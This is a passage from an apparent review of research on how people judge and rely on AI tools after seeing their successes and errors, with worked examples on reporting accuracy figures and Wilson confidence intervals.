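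Herold and colleagues did this, and added AI as a source. In April and May 2025, they recruited 900 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. As planned in advance, they excluded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, which left 810. All participants saw the same 24 records in random order, each showing eight outcomes, either successes or failures. The researchers told 274 of them that the records came from an AI's stock forecasts, 261 that they came from a person's, and 275 that they came from dice. After each record, participants chose whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success.

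The researchers had collected the records beforehand. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and human participants the recent movements of randomly chosen shares in large US companies, and asked whether each share would rise or fall the next day. A dice roll counted as a success if it was above a threshold. Participants in the dice group knew that the threshold stayed the same throughout a record, but not what it was.

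Each record had an inverted partner, which swapped successes and failures, and a reversed partner, which put the same outcomes in the opposite order. One record was SSSSFSFS (S for success, F for failure), which contains six successes. Its inverted partner, FFFFSFSF, contains two but alternates in the same way, so a difference in people's answers shows how they respond to the total. The reversed partner, SFSFSSSS, also contains six successes but ends with four in a row. People who hold the hot-hand belief should expect success more often after SFSFSSSS than after SSSSFSFS.

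The researchers calculated the share of records in one set after which each participant counted on success. They then subtracted the same share for the partner set to measure the participant's reaction. The table shows the averages.

| Change in the record | AI | Person | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mostly failures to mostly successes | +0.560 | +0.608 | +0.296 |
| From early successes to late successes | about 0 | about 0 | −0.136 |
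| From an early run of successes to a late run | about 0 | about 0 | −0.126 |

People reacted strongly to the total number of successes and failures when they thought an AI or a person made the forecasts. They expected success a little over 20% of the time after mostly failures and about 80% after mostly successes. For dice, the figure rose only from about 40% to about 65%.

It is less clear whether participants treated the AI differently from a person. The gap between 0.560 and 0.608 was not significant in a rank test with one score per participant (p = 0.19), but it was significant in a regression on all 19,440 answers (p < 0.001), which Herold and colleagues rely on when they place AI between people and dice. The regression accounts for differences in how optimistic participants are, but not for differences in how strongly they react to a record, so it probably makes the comparison look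 more precise than it is.

But the rank test could easily have missed a small difference. According to the preregistration, *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), a test with 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if a randomly chosen member of one group reacted more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the other at least about 57% of the time.

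The order of the outcomes had almost no effect on average for AI or people. The regression showed a slight reversal for AI, with late successes lowering the odds that participants counted on success by about 18%. The odds were about a third lower after a late run of successes than after an early one. A hot-hand belief would have raised the odds, so the study doesn't show such a belief about AI. People did expect more successes from an AI that had mostly succeeded, which is reasonable when they don't know its accuracy.

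An average near zero could also hide differences in how people react. In an exploratory analysis, Herold and colleagues divided participants by a combined score for numeracy, reflection and resistance to statistical fallacies. In the AI and human groups, low scorers counted on success less often when the successes came late. The order made little difference for high scorers.

The dice group made a clear mistake about order. With a fixed threshold, the order of the rolls has no bearing on the next one, so participants who lowered their expectations after late successes committed the gambler's fallacy. Their weak reaction to the total looks like a mistake too. Someone who thought every threshold equally likely should count on success after all 12 of the mostly successful records and none of the others, which would give a score of 1. The average was 0.296, although participants with high scores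 on the combined measure reacted about as strongly as the AI and human groups. Many of the others may have assumed that dice meant even odds, whatever the record. Rao and Hastie cite evidence that people make this assumption about random devices even when they know little about them.

In a second stage, participants learned how many of their own 24 answers were right, then chose an AI or a human forecaster for one more record. For most records, the researchers had some real examples with a success in ninth place and others with a failure, so they could make some participants do well and others badly without deceiving them. In the AI group, 65% chose the AI again after good results and 47% after bad ones. In the group that had seen only human forecasts, 75% chose the AI after good results and 88% after bad ones. Good results made people somewhat more likely to stay with the source they had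 seen, and this effect did not differ significantly in size between the two groups. Most participants in the dice group, who had seen neither kind of forecaster, also chose the AI.

A yes-or-no answer shows only whether a belief is above or below 50%, so small changes in belief could have switched many answers. Rao and Hastie found a larger bias towards reversal with yes-or-no answers than with probabilities, so the dice result might be smaller on a percentage scale. People also may not always give the answer they think more likely. Rabin describes a well-known habit called probability matching, in which people who expect an outcome 70% of the time predict it in about 70% of cases, although they would be right more often if they always predicted it.

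Asking people to predict the ninth outcome also differs from asking them to judge accuracy. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) gave people the same information for both kinds of judgement. Participants changed their beliefs about the underlying state too little and their forecasts of future outcomes too much. Someone may therefore lose confidence in an AI's next forecast much more than she lowers her estimate of its accuracy.

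The records were unlike those of a dependable tool, since none had more than six successes in eight and half were mostly failures. The long runs all lasted four or five outcomes, so the experiment can't show how people react to a run of two misses or a dozen successes. The forecasts were about share prices, where people may expect luck to matter more than in reading a medical scan. Herold and colleagues did not compare the answers with the true chance of success, so a rise of 0.560 could be too large or too small.

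Lund University still listed the study by Herold and colleagues as a working paper in August 2026, and it does not appear to have been published in a journal.

### Longer runs and lucky forecasts

Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon (2009) found that people tend to expect reversals after short runs and continuation after long ones, as the theory of Rabin and Vayanos predicts. Among short runs, the expectation of a reversal grew as the run got longer. If people judge AI in the same way, runs of four or five might fall near the point where the two expectations cancel out. This could explain why the order made so little difference in the AI group, but testing it would require an experiment with a wider range of run lengths.

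Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) found that after a short run of correct predictions of coin flips, people were willing to pay for the next prediction, even though the flips were plainly random. The run was in the predictor's record rather than in the coin's results. A buyer might believe both that tails was due and that whoever had called the last few flips correctly had a special ability.

Someone who sees a decision-support system get several cases right could credit it with skill for the same reason. But a run of correct predictions is also a perfect record so far, so buyers may have responded to the total number correct rather than to the run. Paying for a prediction is a form of reliance and doesn't necessarily show that the buyer believes it, since a person may pay a little for a prediction she thinks is probably worthless.

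## What users learn by watching results case by case

People who use a tool at work rarely see its record all at once. A dispatcher, for example, gets a prediction, decides what to do, finds out that evening whether the parcel was late, and starts the next day with a slightly different opinion of the tool. Her opinion depends on what she believed at the start, how much she changes her mind after each result, and whether she learns the result.

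### Beliefs move the right way, but slowly

Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants each do three tasks of ten trials with what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning problems and 90% of questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either answered the question themselves or handed it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

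The researchers used the beta-binomial model to calculate how far each person's belief should have moved. They estimated the weight of the starting belief by asking what that person would think after one right or one wrong result. Suppose someone starts out believing the AI is 70% accurate, holds that belief with the weight of ten remembered cases, and then sees the AI get three of ten grammar questions right. Under the model, her estimate should fall to 50%. On average, participants' beliefs moved about half as far as the model required (a slope of 0.52, where 1 is a full update). At that rate, her estimate would fall only to 60%, twice the AI's actual accuracy on the task.

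The slope depends on the hypothetical answers, and some made no sense, such as a belief that would rise after an error. The strictest check left 3,430 usable updates, but looser checks gave similar slopes, from 0.47 to 0.49. Random error in the hypothetical answers would also pull the slope towards zero, so people may be less sluggish than it suggests. Ten trials are too few to show whether people eventually catch up.

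### Starting beliefs and carry-over between tasks

Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3.0 points higher at the start of the next. A simpler analysis, which doesn't account for some people being more optimistic in general, gives 4.3 points. So if a dispatcher believes her delivery tool is 90% accurate and a colleague believes it is 60% accurate, she might initially rate a route planner that the vendor adds to the same screen about 9 to 13 points higher than he does.

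Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational belief because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. The same assistant appeared to do all three tasks, and someone who doesn't know how its abilities vary has some reason to treat a good performance on one as evidence about another. Carry-over misled people here because the researchers gave the AI very different accuracy on each task. The accuracy of a real general-purpose system can easily vary in this way too.

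The researchers varied the order of the tasks and found that the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted participants' starting beliefs on the next. Temperament alone might explain a correlation between two ratings by the same person, but it would not explain this link. The link disappeared once the analysis included participants' beliefs at the end of the previous task, as expected if results affect later expectations by changing beliefs.

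General trust in automation also mattered. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher, before participants had seen the AI do anything on the new task. That is as large as the carry-over from a 20- to 30-point difference in belief about the previous task.

### What happens without outcome feedback

Everyone in that experiment learned the correct answer after every trial. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this feedback. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In most groups, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular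 answer, whether true or false.

On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for the right answer half the time. On the fifth question, the final trial, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer, so the share of participants who switched measures reliance. The table gives this share for conversations with an AI.

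| Experiment | Question on the final trial | Outcome feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One answered correctly with high confidence | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One answered correctly with high confidence | No | 38% | – | 48% |
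| 4 | One answered with high confidence, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.35). Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to the two conditions, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

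In Experiment 1, an assistant that had been wrong four times running, with participants told so each time, still persuaded 61% of them. But these were the questions they were least sure of, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On the fourth trial, which used questions that participants had answered confidently, the same assistant persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful assistant's 21% was not clearly above the 3% or so expected by chance (p = 0.067).

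The 67% also needs careful interpretation, because the assistant in Experiment 3 was always wrong on the final trial. These participants gave up a correct answer to follow an assistant that had been reliable until then. They had learned its record accurately, which made them easier to mislead when it failed. Only 38% of people who had the helpful assistant but no feedback gave up the correct answer.

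Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in an AI and mainly lose it after errors. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with on the first trial, across the helpful and mixed groups. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but the rise was not statistically significant. The mixed AI persuaded only 55%. However, by design, the AI was right on about three quarters of those first trials and only half of the final ones. When the researchers compared trials with the same balance of true and false claims, a good record raised the share of participants persuaded from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). This test was exploratory, but together with the gap between 38% and 67%, it suggests that confirmed successes can also build reliance.

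The fourth experiment also used human advisers. A helpful record made much less difference for them than for the AI. They persuaded 51% of participants after a helpful record and 45% after a mixed one. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or the human advisers, whose messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, may have explained even correct answers badly.

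### Learning from agreement and from one's own knowledge

In these experiments, how often participants relied on an assistant did not always match how accurate they thought it was. Afterwards, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings in Experiment 1 were 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, in Experiment 2, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. The participants in Experiment 2 therefore had some idea that the helpful assistant made fewer errors, even though they followed all three equally often. But the researchers found no such difference among the participants without feedback in Experiment 3, so this awareness may be fragile.

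People can sometimes spot an error because they already know the answer, but they are worst at noticing errors on the questions where they most need help. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right made the AI about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more likely to persuade people who were 50% confident.

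Even when participants rejected a false answer, they did not become noticeably more sceptical of the next one. Perhaps they treated each disagreement as unresolved because nobody confirmed that the assistant was wrong.

Jones and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which people did learn, without feedback, how good an adviser was. In one (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2021), people seemed to learn by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants were wrong half the time and the assistant agreed with them half the time. Their result may therefore understate what people can learn in ordinary use.

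Agreement with a tool is a useful clue to its accuracy only for someone who is usually right. Suppose a dispatcher predicts late deliveries correctly 90% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the tool's. A tool that is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 74% of deliveries, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 58%. For a colleague who is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 56% and 52%. He would need several hundred deliveries to tell the tools apart, and if he took agreement as a measure of accuracy, he would badly underrate the better one.

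Unlike these assistants, most decision-support systems don't argue for their answers. In another part of Experiment 3, participants saw only a one-line message giving the supposedly correct answer, which is closer to a bare recommendation. The pattern was the same, but participants followed the assistants less often. With feedback, 25% followed the assistant with the helpful record and 6% followed the one with the unhelpful record. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants also had less to judge a bare answer by, and without feedback they were no more likely to accept a true one than a false one.

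The dispatcher can see whether each parcel arrived on time, whatever she decided, but many users get slower or less complete feedback. A business that follows an AI's advice and does badly may not know whether to blame the advice. A hospital that tests only the patients its system flags will learn about false alarms but seldom about missed cases, so this feedback could itself mislead users about the system's accuracy.

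### Early, late and serious errors

In the beta-binomial model, the position of an error doesn't affect a user's final belief, but an early error should cause a larger immediate fall because she has seen fewer cases. If a new dispatcher starts out believing that the tool is 80% accurate, and that belief has the weight of ten cases, a miss on the first delivery should lower her estimate by 7.3 percentage points. A miss on the fourteenth, after 13 correct predictions, should lower it by 3.8 points.

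In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) found something similar for trust and reliance. They asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after getting advice from an algorithm. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a period of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

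Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 participants imagined either screening images for military threats or moderating social media for children. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, which came first, last or at a random point. Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the mistake came last and was one that other people had rated as severe.

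The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Freel and colleagues measured trust once, after the final image. By then, people who saw an early error had watched 13 correct classifications after it, while people who saw a late error had watched none. If trust falls after any error and then recovers, as Kahr and colleagues found, a single rating at the end will make late errors look worse than early ones, and it doesn't measure how far trust fell just after an early error. The studies don't settle whether people who give a final verdict on a system, perhaps when renewing a contract, put too much weight on its latest error.

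These results are about trust and reliance, not perceived accuracy, which Freel and colleagues recorded only as a descriptive measure. The difference matters for severity because a severe false alarm and a trivial one reduce accuracy by the same amount, one case in 14. A user who trusts the system less after the severe one may still judge its accuracy correctly. One participant in Freel and colleagues' study called the classifier accurate overall but its mistakes "serious and unacceptable".

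There is moderate evidence that an error's timing and severity reinforce each other. Their combined effect was clear when the analysis included people who saw no error (p = 0.005), but weaker without them (p = 0.08). A severe error at the end lowered trust significantly more than a mild error at the end. However, the researchers do not list a significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the start, the comparison that would isolate timing.

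The only significant differences between particular groups were in the military setting, where trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. In content moderation it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Freel and colleagues infer that people forgive more when the stakes are lower. They may be right, but their main analysis found no significant effect of the setting, and finding a significant difference in one setting but not the other doesn't establish that the settings differ.

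Research on robots has found the same conflicting results about timing. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

The tasks that are difficult for AI systems aren't always the ones that are difficult for people, so a system that fails at something simple may still be good at something complicated. Even so, an error on an easy case might seem to reveal more than an error on a hard one. If a tool can't predict a delivery to the next street, a dispatcher may reasonably doubt its predictions for remote farms.

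In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this with an AI that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each of the 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the AI, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and participants bought the chance at that price only if they had bid at least that much. This rule gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them.

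Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.16).

Someone who cares only about the expected money should bid $0.50 times her chance of success, so the bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had watched success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. A 40-point difference in the record moved the implied chance by only about 12 points, even though participants also saw a summary of the errors before they bid. This looks like slow updating, but there are other explanations. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they might have doubted their skill, and people who dislike risk or effort would bid less whatever they believed.

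Bids measure reliance, and task difficulty may affect beliefs without affecting bids. Anthis and colleagues cite two studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and by Raux and Dreyfuss (2025), in which people gave a system lower accuracy estimates when its errors were on easy tasks. In their own experiment, errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard tasks did, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036), and the questions were about AI in general, not this tool. In an exploratory analysis of participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard tasks. People with fewer expectations of AI may be more inclined to judge it by human standards.

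### Correcting a system can make it seem worse

Some systems ask users to correct the system's errors, which makes the errors hard to overlook. In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, 107 people checked an AI that looked for faces in three sets of 30 photographs. Half only marked each result right or wrong. The others also corrected the errors by deleting boxes the AI had drawn or adding new ones. The researchers told some participants in each group that the AI was learning from their answers, though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

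The claim that correcting errors lowers perceived accuracy even when the system improves comes from an earlier study by the same researchers. They varied whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and people who made corrections underestimated it in every case. The 2026 experiment can't confirm this because accuracy never changed, and it reused the earlier data for two of its four groups. In the 2026 experiment, people who made corrections were more likely to say that the system had got worse. The effect on their accuracy estimates was borderline (p = 0.050), and the paper reports it as not significant in the analysis but as significant in the introduction. Believing that the AI was learning made no detectable difference.

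Perceived accuracy also fell between the first and third sets of photographs in every group. This is more troubling for the idea that experience brings beliefs closer to the truth, because the AI's actual accuracy was constant and participants' estimates moved away from it even though they had judged every result themselves. The researchers suggest that obvious errors are memorable. When they repeated the design with an AI that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, perceived accuracy rose over time, again without any change in actual accuracy, and correcting the AI had no negative effect. They think this is because which words matter in a passage is more a matter of opinion than where a face is.

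### Slow updating and sudden loss of trust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Biswas and colleagues describe this loss of trust as larger than Bayesian updating would justify, and say that it leads people to avoid even algorithms that outperform the alternative. They also found that people update at half the Bayesian rate, and it is not obvious how the two claims fit together.

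One possible answer is that the studies measured different things. A small change in belief can completely change a choice. Suppose the dispatcher thinks that the tool is right 80% of the time and that she is right 78% of the time. If her belief about the tool carries the weight of ten cases, one miss should lower it to 72.7%. Even if she updates at half that rate, her estimate falls to 76.4%, which is below her estimate of her own accuracy and gives her reason to prefer her own judgement. An observer would see her abandon the tool after a single error.

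This can explain individual users' behavior, but it explains a large fall in AI use across a whole group only if many people start close to the point of indifference. The data from Biswas and colleagues show little sign of that. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of handing a question to the AI by a bit less than a fifth. At that rate, a 3.6-point fall in belief would reduce a group's use of the AI from 50% to about 48%.

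Users with high expectations of a tool could lose more confidence in it after an error. In the beta-binomial model, someone who believes a tool is 95% accurate should lower her estimate 19 times as much after a miss as she raises it after a success, so a strong reaction to errors can be rational. The drop can be even larger if she suspects that the tool never fails. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to be perfect or to be right 60% of the time. Her estimate starts at 80%. After a single miss, she knows the tool isn't perfect and should lower her estimate to 60%, and no number of later successes should raise it above that. Even if she adjusted her estimate by only half as much as she should, it would drop by 10 points.

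In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people readily followed the AI in the early trials, before it had any record, which fits this account. But they didn't avoid the AI once it had made mistakes. In Experiment 4, an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded 55% of participants on the final trial, compared with 45% for a human adviser with the same record. Some of the difference may be due to the AI's skill in arguing, which a forecasting algorithm doesn't have.

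Differences in feedback are a weaker explanation. Without feedback, people may never find out about the errors, which explains why an unhelpful assistant could keep its influence. But Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every trial and still found slow updating. The wording of the question doesn't fully explain the results either. Fan, Liang and Peng found that people revise forecasts too much and beliefs about an underlying state too little, yet participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues were forecasting the AI's next answer and revised too little.

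Biswas and colleagues fitted a single slope to successes and failures together, so slow updating on average could combine a strong reaction to failures with almost none to successes. Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as it did after severe errors in the study by Freel and colleagues.

Biswas and colleagues have the data to test directly whether users' trust in an AI and reliance on it drop sharply after an error while their belief about its accuracy changes slowly. After each result, participants stated this belief and rated their trust, and on the next trial they chose whether to use the AI. The test would compare the three measures just after an error and, separately, just after a success.

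## Summaries of past performance

A dispatcher who learns about her tool one delivery at a time may take weeks to form a good estimate of its accuracy. Her firm could instead show her a summary, such as "Right on 160 of 200 deliveries." Someone has to decide which deliveries to count and what being right means, and other reasonable decisions would produce a different number.

### From a log to a number

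Suppose the firm's log for March to May holds 230 predictions. The firm drops 12 because they came from an earlier version of the model, and another 18 because nobody recorded when the parcel arrived. The summary covers the remaining 200.

The firm has to define "late" before counting. A customer may count a parcel as late if it arrives four minutes after its slot, while the depot counts it as on time, and the tool may score differently under the two definitions. If the firm picks the definition after seeing both scores, it will be tempted to pick the one that makes the tool look better.

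Someone also has to check the answers. A scanner can record an arrival time, but in many fields a person has to judge what the right answer was. A radiologist who sees the AI's reading before giving her own may be influenced by it, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is, so she should check the scan without knowing the AI's reading.

A careful summary gives the number of missing outcomes, because they can change the accuracy figure. The tool's accuracy was 73% (160 of 218) if it was wrong on all 18 missing outcomes, and 82% (178 of 218) if it was right on all of them. The firm can safely leave them out only if they resemble the rest, and a parcel that nobody scanned may well have gone astray.

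Outcomes that are recorded late cause a similar problem. Suppose the tool predicts that 20 parcels will be on time, and 16 are. If most drivers upload their logs that evening, but those who ran late upload theirs the next morning, the display will show 16 right out of 16 in the evening and 16 out of 20 the next day, though the tool hasn't changed. The firm can avoid this by waiting a fixed time, perhaps a week, before it scores any prediction.

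Sometimes the prediction changes the outcome. A dispatcher who gets a warning that a parcel will be late may send a second van. If the parcel then arrives on time, the log will count a useful warning as an error. The firm needs to record what the dispatcher did so it can at least report those cases separately.

A hospital that follows up flagged patients more often than the rest has to correct for this when it calculates the system's accuracy. Suppose the system flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of them turn out to be ill. The hospital then tests a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients, and 87 are healthy. The system was right in 147 of the 190 checked cases, or 77%. But each of the 90 represents ten unflagged patients, so the better estimate is 60 + 870 right out of 1,000, or 93%.

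When a vendor releases a new version, it can test that version on the old log and publish an accuracy figure the same day. That figure will probably be too high if the vendor used the same cases to build the new version. The income-prediction model in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) was right on 90% of the cases used to train it and 80% of new ones.

A vendor can also mislead users by choosing which period to report. If a tool is 80% accurate, a vendor that can choose among ten separate windows of 20 cases has about a 90% chance of finding one in which the tool was right at least 90% of the time. The firm should fix the period in advance and keep to it.

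### How much a count can establish

Even a perfectly kept log is only a sample. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a good method for proportions in 1927. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

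[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The formula comes from testing every possible true accuracy and keeping those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. For 160 right out of 200, the interval is centered at 79.4% with a margin of 5.5 points, so it runs from about 74% to 85%.

The dispatcher may care more about the last 20 predictions, which include the four misses in a row. The tool was right on 13 of the 16 before them, so it was right on 13 of 20, or 65%, with an interval of 43% to 82%. That interval includes both 80% and 50%, so these predictions neither establish a decline nor rule one out. The dispatcher also looked at this window because of the misses, which makes a low figure less surprising. If the tool were right on 65 of the last 100, the interval would be 55% to 74%, and she would have good reason to think something had changed.

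| Cases | Right | Share | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checked deliveries | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| City | 135 of 150 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| Rural | 25 of 50 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| Last 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |

A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer for large samples but fails for small ones with few errors. If a tool gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%.

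Neither interval accounts for problems with the log, such as missing outcomes or a biased checker. Both also assume the results are independent, so they are too narrow when hard cases arrive together.

### When an average fits the reader's cases

A firm that publishes accuracy figures for many tools can check their calibration by taking all the tools it listed at about 80% and counting how often they were right the following month. If the firm lists only the tools with the best recent records, later results will tend to be lower than the published figures, because some of those records were partly due to luck.

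If a tool is less accurate on rural routes, its average accuracy across the firm, even when correct, is too high an estimate for a dispatcher with mostly rural routes. A change in the mix of cases can also make a stable tool appear to be getting worse. For example, if ten of a dispatcher's last 20 deliveries were rural, she should have expected 14 correct predictions, and the tool made 13, only one fewer.

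Separate figures for city and rural deliveries solve this problem, but each is based on fewer cases. If the firm divided the rural deliveries among ten depots, it would have about five for each. Five out of five gives an interval of 57% to 100%, so the differences in a long list of such figures would mostly be due to chance.

A model's average accuracy can be reported truthfully and still be far from the accuracy a user sees. For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models that were right on 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of 500 test cases. All four made identical predictions on the 40 cases that participants saw, and 80% of those predictions were right. They designed the models this way so that they could truthfully describe the same predictions as coming from a 60% accurate model or a 95% accurate one.

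The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone shows the same trade-off in public use. For many years the centre drew the cone from circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of its official track errors over the previous five years. This summarised a long record in a form people could read on a map. But the circles were the same size for every storm in an ocean basin that season, so the cone was too wide for a predictable storm and too narrow for an erratic one.

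Readers also need a baseline to compare the accuracy figure with. If 80% of parcels arrive on time, a tool that always predicts "on time" will be right 80% of the time without ever identifying a late parcel.

### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested what people do when they have both a published figure for a model's accuracy and some experience of using the model. In their first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. The researchers either told participants that the model's accuracy on a large data set was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. After 20 cases, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. They then did 20 more cases.

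Before that screen, stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. Afterwards it explained 1.4%. Its effect on self-reported trust shrank by a similar proportion. Most of the effect came from the higher stated accuracies, since people who were told 60% or 70% behaved much like those who were told nothing. Paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference.

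A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% when the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still affected how often people switched after they had seen the model get 100% right, but it had no detectable effect after they had seen it get 55% right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy affected switching even after the model had performed poorly. Yin and colleagues think the wider gap between the stated accuracies explains this. Observed accuracy affected switching whichever figure people had been given.

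Participants never learned whether any single prediction was right, so their "observed accuracy" was a second performance summary, covering 20 of their own cases instead of a large set of other people's. The experiments are therefore a good test of which summary people prefer, but a poor guide to what people learn by watching results one at a time.

Yin and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to 20 cases, as do Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. The worry is fair when stated and observed accuracy differ modestly, because a 90% accurate model will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. It is less fair for the extreme conditions in these experiments. A 90% accurate model would get only 11 of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries, so participants who saw that result were right to doubt that the stated figure applied to their cases.

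Learning that the model was less accurate than advertised did not always reduce reliance. In the first experiment, people who had been told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more after they found out that it had been right on 80% of their cases. Only 3.4% of all participants had done as well as the model, and an exploratory analysis suggested that people were comparing its score with their own. Perceived accuracy may have fallen while reliance rose, but Yin and colleagues couldn't tell, because they measured reliance and trust and did not ask how accurate people thought the model was.

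Rechkemmer and Yin gave 1,224 people a similar task and varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%) and the confidence shown with each prediction. After every case, participants estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. The average of these estimates measures perceived accuracy.

Among people whose model was right on 55% of the early cases, and who did not know this yet, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised perceived accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points and raised the rate of switching by 5.5 points. The effect on perceived accuracy may have been small partly because the screen showed a confidence figure each time, on the same scale as the answer, and participants may have started from that figure. A question about the model's overall accuracy might have produced a larger difference.

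Once people had seen the model's score on the first 20 cases, that score affected them more than the stated accuracy did. The difference between observed scores of 95% and 55% changed perceived accuracy by 0.45 standard deviations and switching by 0.75. The difference between stated accuracies of 90% and 60% changed them by 0.27 and 0.19. As in the earlier study, a high stated accuracy increased switching mainly when the model had also done well on the participant's own cases.

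These results show how far people's beliefs moved, but Rechkemmer and Yin did not analyse whether those beliefs moved closer to the model's accuracy. The age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues is better evidence of that. Stating the AI's accuracy brought people's beliefs closer to it, though many were still far from it.

### Disclosing quality, strengths and limitations

Disclosure seems most useful when a tool is worse than people expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read five transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five; random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half the participants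 learned the AI's score, as both a count and a percentage ("one of the five sets, which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate").

When people didn't know the worst AI's score, using it made them significantly less accurate than they had been alone. When they knew its score, they relied on it less and avoided this drop in accuracy. The best AI improved their accuracy whether or not they knew its score, and knowing it did not change how much they relied on the AI.

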